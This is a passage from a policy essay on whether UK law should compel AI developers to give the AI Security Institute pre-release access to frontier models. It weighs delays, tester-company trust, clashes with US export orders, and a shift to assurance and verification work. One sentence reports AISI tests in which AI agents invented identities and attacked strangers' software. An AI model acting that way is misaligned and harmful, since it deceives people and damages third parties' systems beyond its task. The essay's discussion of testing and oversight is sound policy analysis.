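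The study can't show what effect compulsory testing would have, because Britain had no such law during those eight years. It also relies on public sources for companies' reasons, and a company may prefer to blame regulation when its product isn't ready. Smith uses the figures to argue against new powers, but they aren't enough to support that argument. They do show that rules of another kind have kept some models out of Britain, and that companies have mostly adapted to those rules.

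The length of the delay would depend partly on how Britain arranged its tests. If AISI tested during the 30 days that the American executive order sets aside for US officials, British law need not add any delay. If US officials insisted on finishing first, the British tests would add to the wait, and a company might well launch in America before Britain.

### Trust between testers and companies

Requiring access by law could also make the testing worse. AISI's most useful work on safeguards has depended on things that are hard to write into a law, such as daily conversations with engineers, custom versions of a system, and the written reasoning of its filters. A company that had to provide access might provide only what the law listed and have its lawyers handle the meetings.

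This is the best practical objection, and Narayan relied on a version of it in July. But it depends on companies cooperating only out of friendliness. They also cooperate because AISI finds faults they want to know about, and they would still want to know about them under a statute. Banks and airlines have legal duties to their regulators and still talk to them informally.

Putting the regulator in a separate body would help less than its supporters hope. If AISI's findings could lead the regulator to block a launch, a company would have as much reason to be guarded with AISI as with the regulator. A rule about what AISI passes on would be a more useful protection. For instance, AISI might keep a fault confidential while the company fixes it, and tell the regulator only if a serious fault remained at launch.

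A legal right of access could even improve relations in one respect. If companies couldn't withhold their next model, AISI could publish harsh findings more freely, and companies would know that flattering AISI's managers or complaining to ministers wouldn't get them out of a test.

### A conflict with Washington

The hardest objection is that a company might be unable to obey both its own government and Britain's. The June export-control directive prohibited Anthropic from giving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national. If British law had required Anthropic to give AISI the same models, the company would have had to break one law or the other. It would almost certainly have obeyed its own government and stopped selling in Britain, so a sensible British law would excuse a company in that position.

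The White House's request in September, by contrast, apparently had no legal force. If British law had required access, a company asked informally to hold back a model could have replied that it had no choice. A legal requirement would therefore be most useful against informal American pressure and nearly useless against a formal American order.

A British law could provoke Washington into turning its requests into orders. Washington might also object to the law itself, and ministers had already delayed the earlier bill partly because they feared diverging from the Trump administration. Narayan might have found it harder to lobby privately against the September request if Britain had been threatening American companies with fines.

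Not having a law doesn't protect Britain's access from decisions made in Washington, though. According to GovAI's study, American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation. In July, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) described similar advice to MPs. The science committee warned that week that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies". A minister who decides against legislation to avoid a quarrel should consider that Britain might lose access to some models anyway.

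### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the same events that AISI should depend less on seeing models first, because it can't take privileged access for granted and a legal right to it would need legislation. They think AISI should put more effort into assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are safe and do what their suppliers claim.

AISI would support British assurance firms with shared testing tools and common requirements. The industry around AISI already supports about 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government estimates that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, though that depends on "the right interventions". Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that supporting firms in this way goes beyond AISI's present remit in security research and would need a political decision.

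They would also give AISI a larger research programme with ARIA, the public funder of ambitious research. It could include verification (ways to check a developer's claims without trusting the developer) and technology for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They think AISI could be an honest broker in this work because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. In AISI's own July tests, agents invented identities and attacked strangers' software, which is a good reason to pursue the research on tracing.

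Most of this work would be worth doing under any law. Better verification methods would help a regulator decide whether a company's evidence was good enough, and an international agreement could hardly work without them. But moving testers to standards or procurement would leave fewer people to look for jailbreaks in the week before a launch.

Like AISI, assurance firms would depend on developers for access to models. A hospital can let a British firm test an AI product it has bought, but the firm needs the developer's agreement to examine the underlying model with its safeguards off. A new domestic industry could therefore check how organisations use frontier models but still know little about what the next model can do.
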